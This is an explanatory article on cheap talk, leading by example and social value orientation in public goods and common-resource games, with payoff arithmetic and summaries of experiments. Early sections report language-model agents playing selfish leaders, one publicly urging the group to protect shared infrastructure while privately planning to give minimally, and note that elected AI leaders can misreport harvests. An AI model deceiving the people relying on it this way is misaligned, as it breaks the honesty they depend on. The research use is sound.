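# Cheap talk by self-interested leaders in group resource decisions: when a leader's words and spending differ

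## Shared spending and what a selfish leader gains from it

In many groups, every member pays into a shared fund or draws on a shared stock, and one member leads. The other members, called followers, hear, watch or obey the leader before they decide how much to give or take. A leader can urge followers to be generous while giving little. Economists and psychologists study this problem with small games played for money. Some researchers now use language-model agents as the players. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, produces each agent's messages and choices.

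In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025), five agents maintain the infrastructure of an imagined settlement on Mars, and their leader has instructions to play a selfish character. In a planning meeting, the leader told the group, "Remember, the Port's health comes first," but privately planned to "allocate a minimal amount to the port's health". Economists would class the remark as cheap talk because the leader gave up nothing by making it and was not bound by it. Only experiments can show whether such remarks influence anyone, but what a leader would gain if they do can be calculated.

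### The public goods game

The standard model is the public goods game. Each member of a group receives an endowment of tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and pays it out in equal shares to everyone, including those who put in nothing. A member's payoff is

payoff = (e − c) + m × C / N

where e is the endowment, c the member's own contribution, C the sum of all contributions, m the multiplier and N the number of members. The fraction m/N is the marginal per-capita return: what each member receives from one token in the pot. There is a dilemma when m is above 1 and m/N is below 1, because a token in the pot then grows for the group and shrinks for the member who gave it.

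In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five players have 20 tokens each and the shared pot is multiplied by 1.6, so each token in the pot returns 0.32 tokens to every player. The extreme cases with one leader and four followers are as follows.

| Leader gives | Each follower gives | Leader earns | Each follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 32 | 32 |
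| 0 | 20 | 45.6 | 25.6 |
| 20 | 0 | 6.4 | 26.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

When the four followers give all 80 of their tokens, the leader gets 25.6 tokens back from those contributions, whatever it gives itself. If the leader gives its own 20 tokens, it gets back only 6.4 of them and loses 13.6, and this loss is the same in every row. A player who cares only about tokens therefore gives nothing, and if all five players are like that, the pot stays empty and each keeps 20.

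Each token the leader contributes loses the leader 0.68, and each token a follower contributes earns the leader 0.32. In a group where nobody gives, a selfish leader would gain 25.6 by persuading the followers to give everything, and would lose 13.6 by joining them. The followers can gain too. If all four give everything and the leader gives nothing, each follower earns 25.6 instead of 20, though each would earn 32 if the leader also gave everything. A follower who gives everything alone ends with 6.4.

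A selfish leader should contribute only if followers copy what they see, and each token the leader gives draws more than 2.125 extra tokens from them. For a gift of 20, the four followers together would have to add more than 42.5 tokens, or a little over 10 each. If the leader could raise their contributions just as much with words, the leader would save the 13.6 tokens that the gift costs on net.

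*Information on social value orientation and cooperation in public goods games* (Chai, 2022) reviews experiments in which people gave, on average, about half their endowment in games played once and in the first round of repeated games. Giving in the repeated games then fell to a low level by the last round. Most people are conditional cooperators, who give more when others do. If followers give 10 each, the leader already receives 12.8 from them, and persuasion could at most double that. Conditional cooperation also puts this income at risk, because followers who can see that the leader gives nothing have a reason to stop giving.

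Language-model agents behave more like people at the start of the game than later on. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), first-round giving was close enough to people's to count as equivalent in eight of eleven models, but it did not decline over the rounds as people's does. Letting members pay to punish one another, which raises giving among people, lowered it in four of the nine models that allowed the comparison. Simulated groups are therefore weaker evidence about how followers respond to a stingy leader in later rounds than in the first.

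### A fund with a minimum, and a stock that regrows

In the plain game, a selfish leader can accept an empty pot, but not when everyone loses unless the fund reaches a minimum, which researchers call a collective-risk dilemma. The Mars settlement is an example, because the game ends and all players' points go to zero if its infrastructure fails. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) uses a simpler version with human players. Everyone keeps what they have not spent if the group collects 6 tokens per player, or 30 for a group of five. Otherwise, they have only a 20 per cent chance of keeping it.

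Suppose the leader has 10 tokens left and the group is 3 short. If the group fails, the leader keeps 2 tokens on average. Paying the missing 3 leaves 7 for certain, so a selfish leader who expects nobody else to step in will pay, and would pay up to 8. But if the leader can persuade a follower to cover the gap, it keeps all 10. A selfish leader can therefore say "The fund comes first" sincerely, because it benefits when the fund succeeds, while still hoping that others will pay.

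A minimum also changes the effect of a generous example. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, compared funds with and without a minimum. In one of their games with a minimum, two players hold 24 tokens each, and both receive another 20 if their contributions total at least 24. If each gives 12, both end with 32. If one gives only 5, the other can still end with 25 by giving 19, which is slightly better than keeping 24 and letting the fund fail, and the player who gave 5 ends with 39. Without a minimum, players can reward generosity by returning it when the game runs over many rounds. Wang and colleagues point out that when contributions are near the minimum, a player who gives more may instead prompt the other to give less.

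The other variant replaces giving with restraint. Members harvest from a common stock, and whatever they leave regrows. In the simulation by Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, eight language-model agents each decide privately how much to take. The remainder then grows by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a fixed capacity, and the game ends if the stock drops below a small minimum such as 5 units. The harvest per member that just lets the stock refill is

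sustainable harvest = (S × ρ − M) / (k × ρ), or zero if that is negative

with S the current stock, ρ the growth factor, M the capacity and k the number of members. For a full stock of 100 units, eight members and the average growth factor of 2, it comes to 6.25 each: together they take 50, and the 50 that remain double to 100.

If the leader instead takes 26.25 while the other seven keep to 6.25, only 30 units remain. They grow to 60, and the sustainable harvest next time is 1.25 each. If everyone then holds back to let the stock recover, the leader gains 20 units at once and loses 5 later, while each follower only loses 5. As with the fund, the leader profits from the others' restraint without sharing in it, but here taking more also reduces the leader's own future income, and a run of bad growth could wipe out the stock.

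### Social value orientation

This analysis assumes a leader who wants only tokens for itself. To compare such leaders with generous ones, researchers use social value orientation (SVO), which measures how much weight a person or agent puts on others' payoffs relative to its own. Slumbers and colleagues describe it as a point on a circle, with one's own reward on the horizontal axis and the average reward of the others on the vertical. The score is the angle of that point. An agent at 0 degrees gives others' rewards no weight, one at 45 degrees weighs them equally with its own, and one below 0 degrees values their losses.

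The usual test is the slider measure that Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) introduced in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*. A person makes six choices, each along a range of ways to divide points between themselves and a stranger. One range runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to the reverse. Another fixes one's own share at 85 and lets the other's vary from 85 down to 15, so that generosity is free and spite is too. The score comes from the average given to oneself and the average given to the other:

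SVO angle = arctan [(average to other − 50) / (average to self − 50)]

A person who always picks the most for themselves and, where their own share is fixed, lets the other have 85 averages 92.5 for self and 55.8 for the other. This gives an angle of 7.82 degrees, the most common score in Murphy and colleagues' sample. A person who always picks the most equal split averages about 82 for self and 75 for the other, which gives 37.48 degrees.

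| Band | Angle | Score of a fully consistent member |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | above 57.15° | 61.39° |
| Pro-social | 22.45° to 57.15° | 37.09° to 52.91° |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −7.82° to 7.82° |
| Competitive | below −12.04° | −16.26° |

The borders are midpoints between neighbouring ideal scores. For example, 22.45 is halfway between 7.82 and 37.09. Studies that need only two groups usually split people at 22.45, calling those below it pro-self and those above it pro-social. The leader in the Mars example had an angle of −15 degrees, which represents a competitive preference for being ahead of others. In the public goods game, this leader has the same incentive as an individualist to give nothing, because one member's lead over another equals the difference between their contributions. If the followers each give 20 tokens and the leader gives nothing, the leader finishes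 20 tokens ahead of each follower.

A leader's angle does not translate directly into an amount contributed. In the five-player game, each token a leader contributes lowers the leader's own payoff by 0.68 and raises the average payoff of the others by 0.32. The circle definition uses that average, so contributing is worthwhile only above about 65 degrees, and nearly all pro-social leaders would give nothing. Adding up the others' gains instead lowers the threshold to 28 degrees. Pro-social leaders who contribute at lower angles must have some further reason, such as a norm or the hope that others will follow.

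People's scores are fairly stable. In *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) gave the test every month for half a year to a sample that began with 495 Dutch adults. The intra-class correlation, which measures how consistent each person's scores are, was 0.78. They advise against dividing the scale into categories because doing so makes people look less stable than they are. The average score was 28.4 degrees, only six above the line between pro-self and pro-social, so a small change can move a person across it. The score is also not a strong predictor of any one decision. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people take the test and then play a single prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game of cooperation or betrayal, and the correlation between score and cooperation was 0.24.

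With language models, it matters whether researchers measure the angle or assign it. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave the slider test to eight models. Average scores shifted when the same options appeared in reverse order, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 moved from self-interested to pro-social when prompted to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. But when they assigned the models real people's test answers, higher angles generally led to more cooperative play in a two-player game about splitting a growing sum. A "selfish" language-model leader is therefore best understood as a model playing a selfish role, which it can do fairly consistently whatever its own leanings, if it has any.

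### What a leader can do

Studies also differ in what they let the leader do, and results from one kind of leader may not apply to another. The leader in the Mars game has a title and can argue in the meeting, but cannot make anyone comply.

In Chai's experiments on leadership, the leader moves first, and followers decide how much to give for each amount the leader might contribute, so the leader's contribution can influence theirs. In one of these experiments, the leader can also send followers a true or false message about the leader's own social value orientation (SVO) type.

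Leaders in Faulkner and colleagues' simulation have to win an election. Candidates write policies for managing the stock, and the one who gets the most votes from members becomes leader. Only the leader sees how much each member really harvested, and the leader then writes the report that opens the group's discussion. The leader can therefore mislead followers about what has already happened as well as about what it intends to do.

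The strongest leaders can reward and punish. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, the manager sees every contribution, while the workers see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and 10 on rewards. Each token spent lowers the manager's own payoff by one and lowers or raises a worker's by three. The manager may be appointed or elected, and in some versions it can speak to workers in public and in private. A worker who keeps all 20 tokens earns 13.6 more than by contributing them, but five punishment tokens take away 15. If the worker then contributes 20 in the next round, the manager's share is 6.4, more than the five tokens it spent on punishment. A selfish manager can therefore profit from punishing workers who don't contribute, even when it doesn't contribute itself.

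Followers in such a game cannot fine the leader. In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), the leader can fine members and may profit privately from that power, but the rules set the leader's own fine at zero.

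## Cheap talk: when costless words can inform

A leader who cannot fine or reward anyone can still talk. Whether followers should listen depends partly on the leader's honesty, but mostly on what the leader would gain from being believed. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s. In their theory, a selfish leader's promise is worthless in the basic public goods game but can be informative in some games that resemble a real fund.

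### What makes talk cheap

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines cheap talk as costless, non-binding messages that nobody can verify. "Costless" means that the words do not directly change anyone's payoff, though they can still change payoffs a great deal through what listeners do next. A speech that persuades every follower to give everything is still cheap talk, because the leader would have lost nothing if the speech had failed. Followers cannot verify the words when they hear them, but they may well find out the truth after they have contributed.

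In an experiment reported in *Words versus actions as a means to influence cooperation in social dilemma situations* (Pogrebna, Krantz and colleagues, 2011), the leader of a group of three announces whether they will put their €10 into the pot. All three members then decide at the same time. The announcement is non-binding, so the leader can do the opposite. In another version, the leader actually decides whether to contribute before the others do, so the followers respond to an action instead of cheap talk.

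Cheap talk can be true, false or meaningless, whereas a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, separates cheap talk from games of "persuasion" or "verifiable disclosure", in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A leader who decides whether to show followers the fund's accounts is in a persuasion game, while one who only tells them what the accounts contain is engaging in cheap talk.

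### How much a biased speaker can convey

Farrell and Rabin begin with a job applicant who knows her ability when the employer does not. If she would be miserable in a job that did not suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

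Most cases lie between these extremes, and Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed them in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a sender knows a number that matters to both sides and sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. The sender prefers a somewhat different action from the one that is best for the receiver.

Suppose a fund needs between 0 and 100 tokens, with every amount equally likely, and only the leader knows the amount. A single follower decides how much to pay and wants to pay exactly what the fund needs. The leader wants the follower to pay 10 tokens more than that. Each person's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the payment and the amount that person wants.

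The leader cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the follower believed it, the leader would add 10 to the true one. A follower who foresaw this would subtract 10, the leader would then add 20, and so on. But the leader can credibly use vaguer words. Suppose it says only that the need is "small" or "large", and the follower understands "small" as below 30. The follower then pays the middle of the indicated range, which is 15 for "small" and 65 for "large". A leader who knows that the need is exactly 30 wants a payment of 40, which is 25 away from both, so it has no preference between the two words. Below 30, "small" brings the payment closer to what the leader wants, and above 30, "large" does, so the leader has no reason to lie even though it is biased.

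For a cushion of b tokens, the boundary between the two words is

boundary = 50 − 2b

With a cushion of 5, the two can sustain three words: one for needs below 13.3, one for needs from 13.3 to 46.7, and one for needs above 46.7. With a cushion of 25 or more, the boundary falls to zero and no message can convey any information.

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, the sender divides the possible values into ranges and reveals only which range contains the true value. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player would gain by changing alone.) They also showed, under further assumptions, that before the sender learns the value, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most ranges, and that the receiver does better in it when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors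 in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was correct.

Another equilibrium always exists in which words have no effect. If the follower ignores whatever the leader says, the leader has no reason to choose one message over another, and if the messages are arbitrary, the follower is right to ignore them. Economists call this babbling, and it is possible even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd in that case, arguing that people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, followers will disregard a leader who has a reason to mislead them, but they will not ignore plain words for no reason.

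### Two tests for a statement of intent

A leader who says "I will give 20" can still choose to give a different amount. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true.

Telling a friend who wants to eat together "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests. For the prisoner's dilemma, Farrell and Rabin consider the sentence "I will put in high effort; I expect you to do the same," which fails both. The speaker earns more by slacking even if the partner believes the promise, and wants the partner to work hard whatever the speaker plans to do.

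A message can also pass one test and fail the other. Aumann (1990), in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, used a game called the stag hunt. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter whose partner believes it does best by hunting stag. But it is not self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also wants the partner to hunt stag, to get 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that even an agreement to hunt stag conveys nothing about what the players will do. Farrell and Rabin found this argument forceful but suspected that talk would help anyway.

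Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the disagreement with 252 people in Barcelona. In each pair, one player sent the other a message stating an intention, and then both chose. In stag hunts, pairs reached the better joint outcome 86 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent when nobody could send a message. In the prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate, but only about a tenth of those senders and about a tenth of their partners did. So messages influenced choices when the sender would want to follow through, even if a player planning to hunt rabbit could have sent the same message, and had almost no influence when the sender would not.

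The rate of the good outcome in the stag hunt fell to 38 per cent when everyone knew that senders had made their choice before writing the message. A leader's message may likewise be less effective if the leader fixes its own contribution before addressing the group.

Other evidence is closer to Aumann's view. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, let both players send messages in a similar game. Charness reports that players announced the better choice 81 per cent of the time but made that choice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when there were no messages. Charness then used the same payoffs with one written message and got the good outcome in 84 per cent of pairs, so the payoffs alone cannot explain the difference between the two results. A leader who speaks to a silent group is closer to Charness's set-up.

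### The case against a selfish leader's promise

In the five-player game, a leader tells the group, "I will contribute, so should you." There is an argument that followers learn nothing from this.

1. The leader wants only tokens for itself, and the group plays once.
2. Each token the leader gives costs it 0.68 on net, whatever the followers do. It will therefore give nothing even if they believe the promise.
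3. Each token a follower gives earns the leader 0.32. The leader therefore wants followers to believe whatever makes them give more, true or not.
4. The sentence costs nothing to say, and no follower can check it before paying.
5. It follows that the leader would say the same thing whatever it planned to give, so the sentence carries no information about its plan.
6. Followers also want only tokens, and each token they give costs them 0.68 too. Even a follower who believed the promise would keep everything.

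Conclusion: the promise should change nobody's contribution.

If followers already know that the leader is selfish, they can predict from premise 2 what it will give and don't need to listen. Premises 3 and 4, which explain why a selfish leader would talk exactly like a generous one, matter when followers are unsure which kind they have. If premise 6 is true, a selfish leader gains nothing by lying, because nobody would respond. A false promise benefits the leader only if some followers are less selfish than the argument assumes.

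### When the fund has a minimum

Premise 2 fails if the fund's success can depend on the leader's own tokens. For example, suppose five members hold 20 tokens each and the fund needs 60 of the 100. As in the earlier game with a minimum, members keep their unspent tokens if the fund fills, and otherwise have only a 20 per cent chance of keeping them. The four followers can reach 60 by giving 15 each, or all five members can give 12 each.

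| Plan | Leader gives | Each follower gives | Leader ends with | Each follower ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers pay | 0 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Equal shares | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Nobody pays | 0 | 0 | 4 on average | 4 on average |

In each row, no member can gain by changing only their own contribution. A follower who drops out of the first plan causes the fund to fail and expects 4 tokens instead of 5. A leader who drops out of the equal-shares plan expects 4 instead of 8.

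Here a selfish leader can credibly say, "I will give 12 if you each do the same." If followers believe this and give 12 each, they reach 48, and the leader must supply the rest for the fund to succeed. A leader who planned to give nothing would not want them to believe it, because the fund would then fail. Such a statement can benefit everyone a good deal, because without one the group might easily end up with nobody paying.

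Talk gets the fund filled, but it also lets the leader choose who fills it. The message "I am giving nothing, so you must each give 15" is just as credible as a proposal for equal shares. If the followers believe it, their best reply is to give 15 each, and the leader then has no reason to add anything. The leader ends with 20 tokens under this plan and 8 under equal shares, so a selfish leader who is the only one to speak will propose it, perhaps with a reason why its own tokens are not available.

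If followers can reply, they will argue for equal shares. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) analyses firms that each want to enter a market with room for only one. Like a leader and followers, these firms have some interests in common and others that conflict. Talk helped the firms coordinate some of the time, but never completely if their interests conflicted even slightly.

Distrust can also lead a leader to break a promise that was sincere when made. If the leader promises 12 but the followers give 15 each to be safe, they reach 60 on their own. A leader who expects this has no reason to contribute the promised 12.

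Nor is a shared interest always enough. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, studied a game in which each player chooses an effort level and earns

payoff = a + b × (lowest effort in the group) − c × (own effort)

with b larger than c. Everyone does best if all choose the highest effort, but one low choice wastes the effort of the others. The leader suggested a level, and all players, including the leader, then chose at the same time. Dong and colleagues deliberately made effort expensive relative to its benefit. With a leader, only about 30 to 40 per cent of groups kept their minimum from sliding to the lowest level, and groups that had already slid there did not escape for long. A sizeable minority of followers chose the lowest effort whatever the leader suggested, and some leaders did not dare to make the high effort they had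 just recommended. These leaders broke their word because they feared that others would not follow, although they would have gained if everyone had.

### What the leader knows about the fund

A leader may also know something about the fund that followers do not, such as how much it needs or how much a contribution will return. This information could help followers even if the leader's promises do not.

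In the linear game, however, a selfish leader's claim about the return is no more informative than its promise. If the multiplier were 0.5 instead of 1.6, each token contributed would reduce the group's total earnings, but a follower's token would still earn the leader 0.10. Because the leader gains from followers' giving in both cases, it would always claim that returns are high. Private knowledge makes a leader's talk informative only if the leader loses something when followers give while returns are low.

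A fund with a minimum often meets this condition. A leader whose own tokens are at risk does not want the group to fall short. If the group must fill the fund again next month, the leader also does not want followers to exhaust themselves today. "We need 60 tokens" can then be truthful and useful.

Even an accurate account of the need does not show who will contribute. Followers who hear an urgent, accurate account may infer that the speaker intends to help, but a leader who plans to give nothing has just as much reason to offer one as a leader who plans to give 12. The leader in the Mars simulation who urged the group to put the port first may have been right about the port. Followers therefore need to apply the tests separately to what a leader says about the fund and what it says about its own contribution.

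### Dislike of lying, and followers who match

Premise 4 assumes that lying carries no penalty, but many people dislike lying. Kartik's model of lying costs subtracts a penalty for misreporting from the sender's payoff. In an earlier paper, *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2004), Kartik points out that people usually communicate through several channels, not all of which allow costless misrepresentation.

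In the five-player game, a leader who promises 20 tokens but gives none saves 13.6 on net, so the leader will honor the promise only if breaking it feels worse than losing 13.6 tokens. Charness's prisoner's dilemma suggests that this dislike of breaking a promise can be weak. Senders broke 64 of their 71 promises to cooperate, for a gain of 30 or 60 pesetas (about 20 or 40 US cents at the time), depending on the partner's choice.

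A leader who strongly dislikes lying can also easily avoid it by talking about the need without making a promise. "The fund depends on all of us" may be true, and nobody can later accuse the leader of breaking its word.

Premise 6 is weaker still, because most people are conditional cooperators. Farrell and Rabin note that people offered moderate stakes often treat the prisoner's dilemma as if it were a stag hunt, wanting to cooperate if the other player does. A believable promise gives such followers a reason to contribute. If it raises four followers' contributions from 5 tokens to 15 each, a leader who contributes nothing gains 12.8.

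This makes lying more tempting but does not make the promise more informative. Suppose followers think that four leaders in ten would give 20 tokens and the rest nothing. If every leader makes the same promise, followers should still expect 8 tokens on average, as they did before anyone spoke. But an appeal to the whole group can work because each follower knows that the others heard it too and may expect them to give more. Conditional cooperators might then give more themselves, even if they do not believe the leader's own promise.

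The experiment by Pogrebna and colleagues is a fairly direct test. Groups of three stayed together for 20 rounds, with a leader drawn at random each round, and members could give all of their €10 or none. Members gave significantly more when the leader could make an announcement than in groups where nobody could, although selfish players should have ignored it. When a leader failed to make the announced contribution, giving fell afterwards, even though the next draw could pick a different leader.

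Cheap talk therefore worked in this dilemma but not in Charness's. One likely reason is that Charness's players met a new anonymous partner each round, while these groups had a shared future to protect. The leaders were also ordinary participants, and some presumably meant what they announced. Followers who know their leader is selfish have less reason to respond to an announcement.

### Leaders who hold back to stay credible

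Repeated play changes premise 1, since a selfish leader may now protect its credibility in order to use it later. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, tested this with 690 participants at Florida State University. Each group had five investors and one advisor, who was the leader. An investor could keep 7 points or invest them and receive

payoff from investing = n + θ

where n is the number who invest and θ is the quality of the project, a whole number from 0 to 5 with equal chances. Even at the highest quality, investing alone pays only 6, so each investor needs to believe both that the project is good and that others will join.

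Investors did not know θ. The advisor saw an estimate of it, correct 80 per cent of the time in most versions, and sent the message "Invest" or "Don't Invest". The advisor earned 10 points if all five invested and 2 otherwise, except when quality was 0, in which case it earned 10 only if nobody invested.

| Quality | Each investor's payoff if all invest | What investors want | What the advisor wants |
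|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | No investment | No investment |
| 1 | 6 | No investment | Full investment |
| 2 | 7 | Indifferent | Full investment |
| 3 to 5 | 8 to 10 | Full investment | Full investment |

In a single round, there is an equilibrium in which the advisor says "Invest" unless the estimate is 0, and investors obey. Obeying sometimes loses them points, but they do it because they average 7.73 points that way, compared with 7 if they never invest. The advisor averages 9.47. In a second, "babbling" equilibrium, nobody listens or invests, and the advisor averages 3.33.

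Over many rounds, investors can do slightly better by punishing bad advice. If they refuse to invest for two rounds after the advisor recommends a project of quality 0 or 1, the advisor does best by recommending only projects whose quality it estimates at 2 or more. When its estimate is 1, it then takes 2 points instead of recommending the project and probably getting 10.

Groups played 10 rounds without advice, 20 with it, and 20 more after the advisors had moved to new groups. By the tenth round only 25 per cent of investors were still investing, so advisors had to persuade people who had learned not to invest. In the four main versions of the experiment, advice led more investors to fund good projects and fewer to fund bad ones. During the first 20 rounds with advice, an average of 2.87 of the five investors put money into projects of quality 2 or more, up from 1.64 without advice, and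 0.81 put money into worse projects, down from 1.90.

Many advisors did hold back recommendations. Of the 84 in the main versions, 12 consistently recommended everything with an estimate above 0, 24 recommended only those with an estimate of at least 2, and 20 were stricter. The other 28 followed no steady rule. Most advisors who changed rules after moving to a new group became more cautious. When advisors could also report their estimate as a number, 86 per cent of the reports in the first 20 rounds were true, although exaggeration cost nothing. This honesty could reflect a dislike of lying as well as concern for credibility.

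After an advisor gave bad advice by recommending a project of quality 0 or 1, an estimated 0.7 fewer investors invested each of the next two times it said "Invest". By the third time the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. In three of the four main versions, investors never saw the advisor's actual estimate and could not tell a lie from an honest error, so some advisors lost investment because of bad luck. New groups could also see an advisor's record. An average of 4.08 investors followed a recommendation from advisors who had given no bad advice before, compared with 2.92 for those who had given it at least twice.

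Restraint seems to have benefited advisors. Among groups that had started with little investment, advisors who waited for an estimate of 2 were more than twice as likely as others to earn above the median. Advisors chose their own rules, so the successful ones may have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues therefore had a computer send "Invest" whenever the estimate was above 0. Investors followed this advice 67 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for human advisors in the basic version. This aggressive rule left investors worse off, and it earned advisors no more once the researchers controlled for differences in luck and history. Distrust of an automatic message may partly explain these results, since investors knew that the advisor didn't control it.

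In a final version, investors saw the same estimate as the advisor, so the advice gave them no new information about the project. They still followed it about as often. An average of 4.00 investors acted on a recommendation to invest, compared with 4.01 when only the advisor had the estimate. The message gave them a reason to expect the others to invest. The advisor had no money of its own to invest, so investors could judge it by how its advice turned out, but not by whether it followed that advice itself.

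## Costly signals: leading by example compared with leading by words

A leader can also pay into the fund first and let followers see the amount before they decide. Economists call this leading by example. Leading by words means making a non-binding suggestion, pledge or appeal before anyone contributes. Because an example costs the leader money, it can be more trustworthy than a promise, but only under a particular condition. In some experiments, words have influenced followers just as much.

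### When a cost makes an act informative

A costly signal is an act that informs others because it is worth its cost to one type of sender but not to another. Here the sender is the leader, and "type" means whatever followers cannot observe, such as whether the leader is generous or knows the project to be a good one.

A costly gift shows that a leader is generous only if a selfish leader would lose by copying it. In the five-player game, where each token in the pot returns 0.32 to every player, a leader who gives 20 tokens loses 13.6 on net. Suppose each of the four followers takes this gift as proof of generosity and gives 5 more tokens. Those 20 extra tokens return 6.4 to the leader, so a selfish leader who copied the gift would still lose 7.2. Followers can therefore conclude that a leader who gives 20 cares about something besides their own tokens.

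Now suppose each follower responds with 12 extra tokens. The leader gets back 15.4, which is more than the gift cost, so a selfish leader will also give 20. The gift costs as much as before, but followers can no longer tell the two kinds of leader apart. The more strongly followers respond to an example, the less it reveals about the leader's motives. Followers may not mind much, because the leader contributes 20 tokens either way.

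### A leader who knows more than the followers

In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, Hermalin (1998) used this idea to explain why people voluntarily follow a leader who has reasons to mislead them. In the model, only the leader knows how productive the team's joint effort will be. As in the public goods game, the leader gains from the others' effort even when returns are low, so the others have no reason to believe the leader's announcements. But they can believe the leader if the leader first works harder than would be worthwhile on a poor project.

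The arithmetic is simplest with two people. Let productivity θ be 1 for a good project and 0.5 for a poor one. The pair produce θ times their combined effort and split the output equally, and effort has a rising cost:

payoff = θ × (own effort + partner's effort) / 2 − (own effort)² / 2

Each person does best by choosing an effort equal to half of what they believe the project's productivity to be. A follower therefore chooses an effort of 0.5 if they think the project is good and 0.25 if they think it is poor.

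| What the leader does | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the project is poor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.094 |
| Says it is good, and is believed | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.156 |
| Works 0.5, and is believed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Works 0.604, and is believed | 0.604 | 0.5 | 0.094 |

If the follower believed words, lying would raise the leader's earnings from 0.094 to 0.156, so words alone fail.

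An effort of 0.5 is what a leader with a good project would choose if the follower already knew the truth. It costs four times as much as an effort of 0.25, yet a leader with a poor project would still gain by copying it, so the follower should not trust it either. Copying stops being profitable at the effort e for which

(e + 0.5) / 4 − e² / 2 = 0.09375

The solution is e = (0.5 + √0.5) / 2, or about 0.604. At this level of effort, a leader with a poor project earns the same by pretending as by being honest. With any more effort, the leader earns less by pretending.

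A leader with a good project is willing to work 0.604, because each unit of its effort produces twice as much as it would on a poor project. The leader earns 0.370 if it works that hard and the follower believes the project is good. If it worked only 0.5 and the follower thought the project was poor, it would earn 0.25. It would be willing to work as much as 1 to avoid that outcome.

The need for proof also makes the pair better off. If both had known from the start that the project was good, each would have worked 0.5 and earned 0.375, for a total of 0.75. When the leader has to prove it, the leader earns slightly less, 0.370, but the follower earns 0.427, for a total of about 0.80. The pair would earn the most, 1 in total, if each worked 1, but people who keep only half of what they produce work less than that. Having to convince the follower moves the leader part of the way to 1.

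Zhou (2012), in *Economics of Leadership and Hierarchy*, analyses a three-person version in which productivity can take any positive value. The leader works twice as hard as they would if everyone knew the productivity, and total welfare is a fifth higher. Welfare rises by about another 14 per cent if only one follower sees the leader's effort and the other sees only the first follower's effort. The middle member then has to set an example too. Zhou suggests that a charity could raise more by asking donors one after another without showing each of them all the earlier donations.

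The leader in these models is entirely selfish and works hard to get the others to do the same. That effort is evidence about the project, not the leader's character, so a follower who sees it has good reason to follow, whatever they think of the leader.

In the experiments that compare words with examples, however, players usually know the return on a contribution, so the leader has no private information about the project to reveal. If leaders still change what followers do, it is probably because of conditional cooperation and because leaders affect what followers expect of one another.

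### How strongly followers respond to an example

Eisenkopf and Kölpin, in *Leading-by-Example*, pooled individual decisions from 14 experiments in which one member of a fixed group contributed before the others. Eleven of the experiments also had groups without a leader, allowing a comparison across 369 groups. Having a leader go first raised average contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points of the endowment, depending on the controls for differences between experiments. Contributions fell over the rounds in both kinds of group, but groups with a leader continued to contribute more.

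Leaders in the pooled experiments gave 60 per cent of their endowment on average, and followers gave 48 per cent. Leaders therefore earned less than their followers, and in some experiments they earned less than members of groups without a leader.

For every extra token a leader gave, each follower gave about 0.7 more. At that rate, the four followers in the five-player game would add 2.8 tokens for each of the leader's, more than the 2.125 a selfish leader needs to break even. A selfish leader who gave 20 would end up about 4 tokens better off than one who gave nothing. The true response is probably weaker, because leaders and followers both give more in groups that are already cooperating well. But followers also gave more when the leader did in some experiments that asked them in advance what they would give for each amount the leader might contribute. A generous example may therefore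 come from a selfish leader who expects followers to match it. Eisenkopf and Kölpin reach a similar conclusion from a model in which people dislike unequal outcomes. When the leader's choice decides whether others cooperate, the leader's decision depends on how many followers will match the gift, not on how bad the leader would feel about earning more than they do.

The effect of a leader's example also seems to depend on group size. Their estimates imply that it raises contributions by about 17 percentage points in groups of three, 11 in groups of four and almost nothing in groups of six. Only two of the eleven experiments used groups of six, so the last figure is uncertain.

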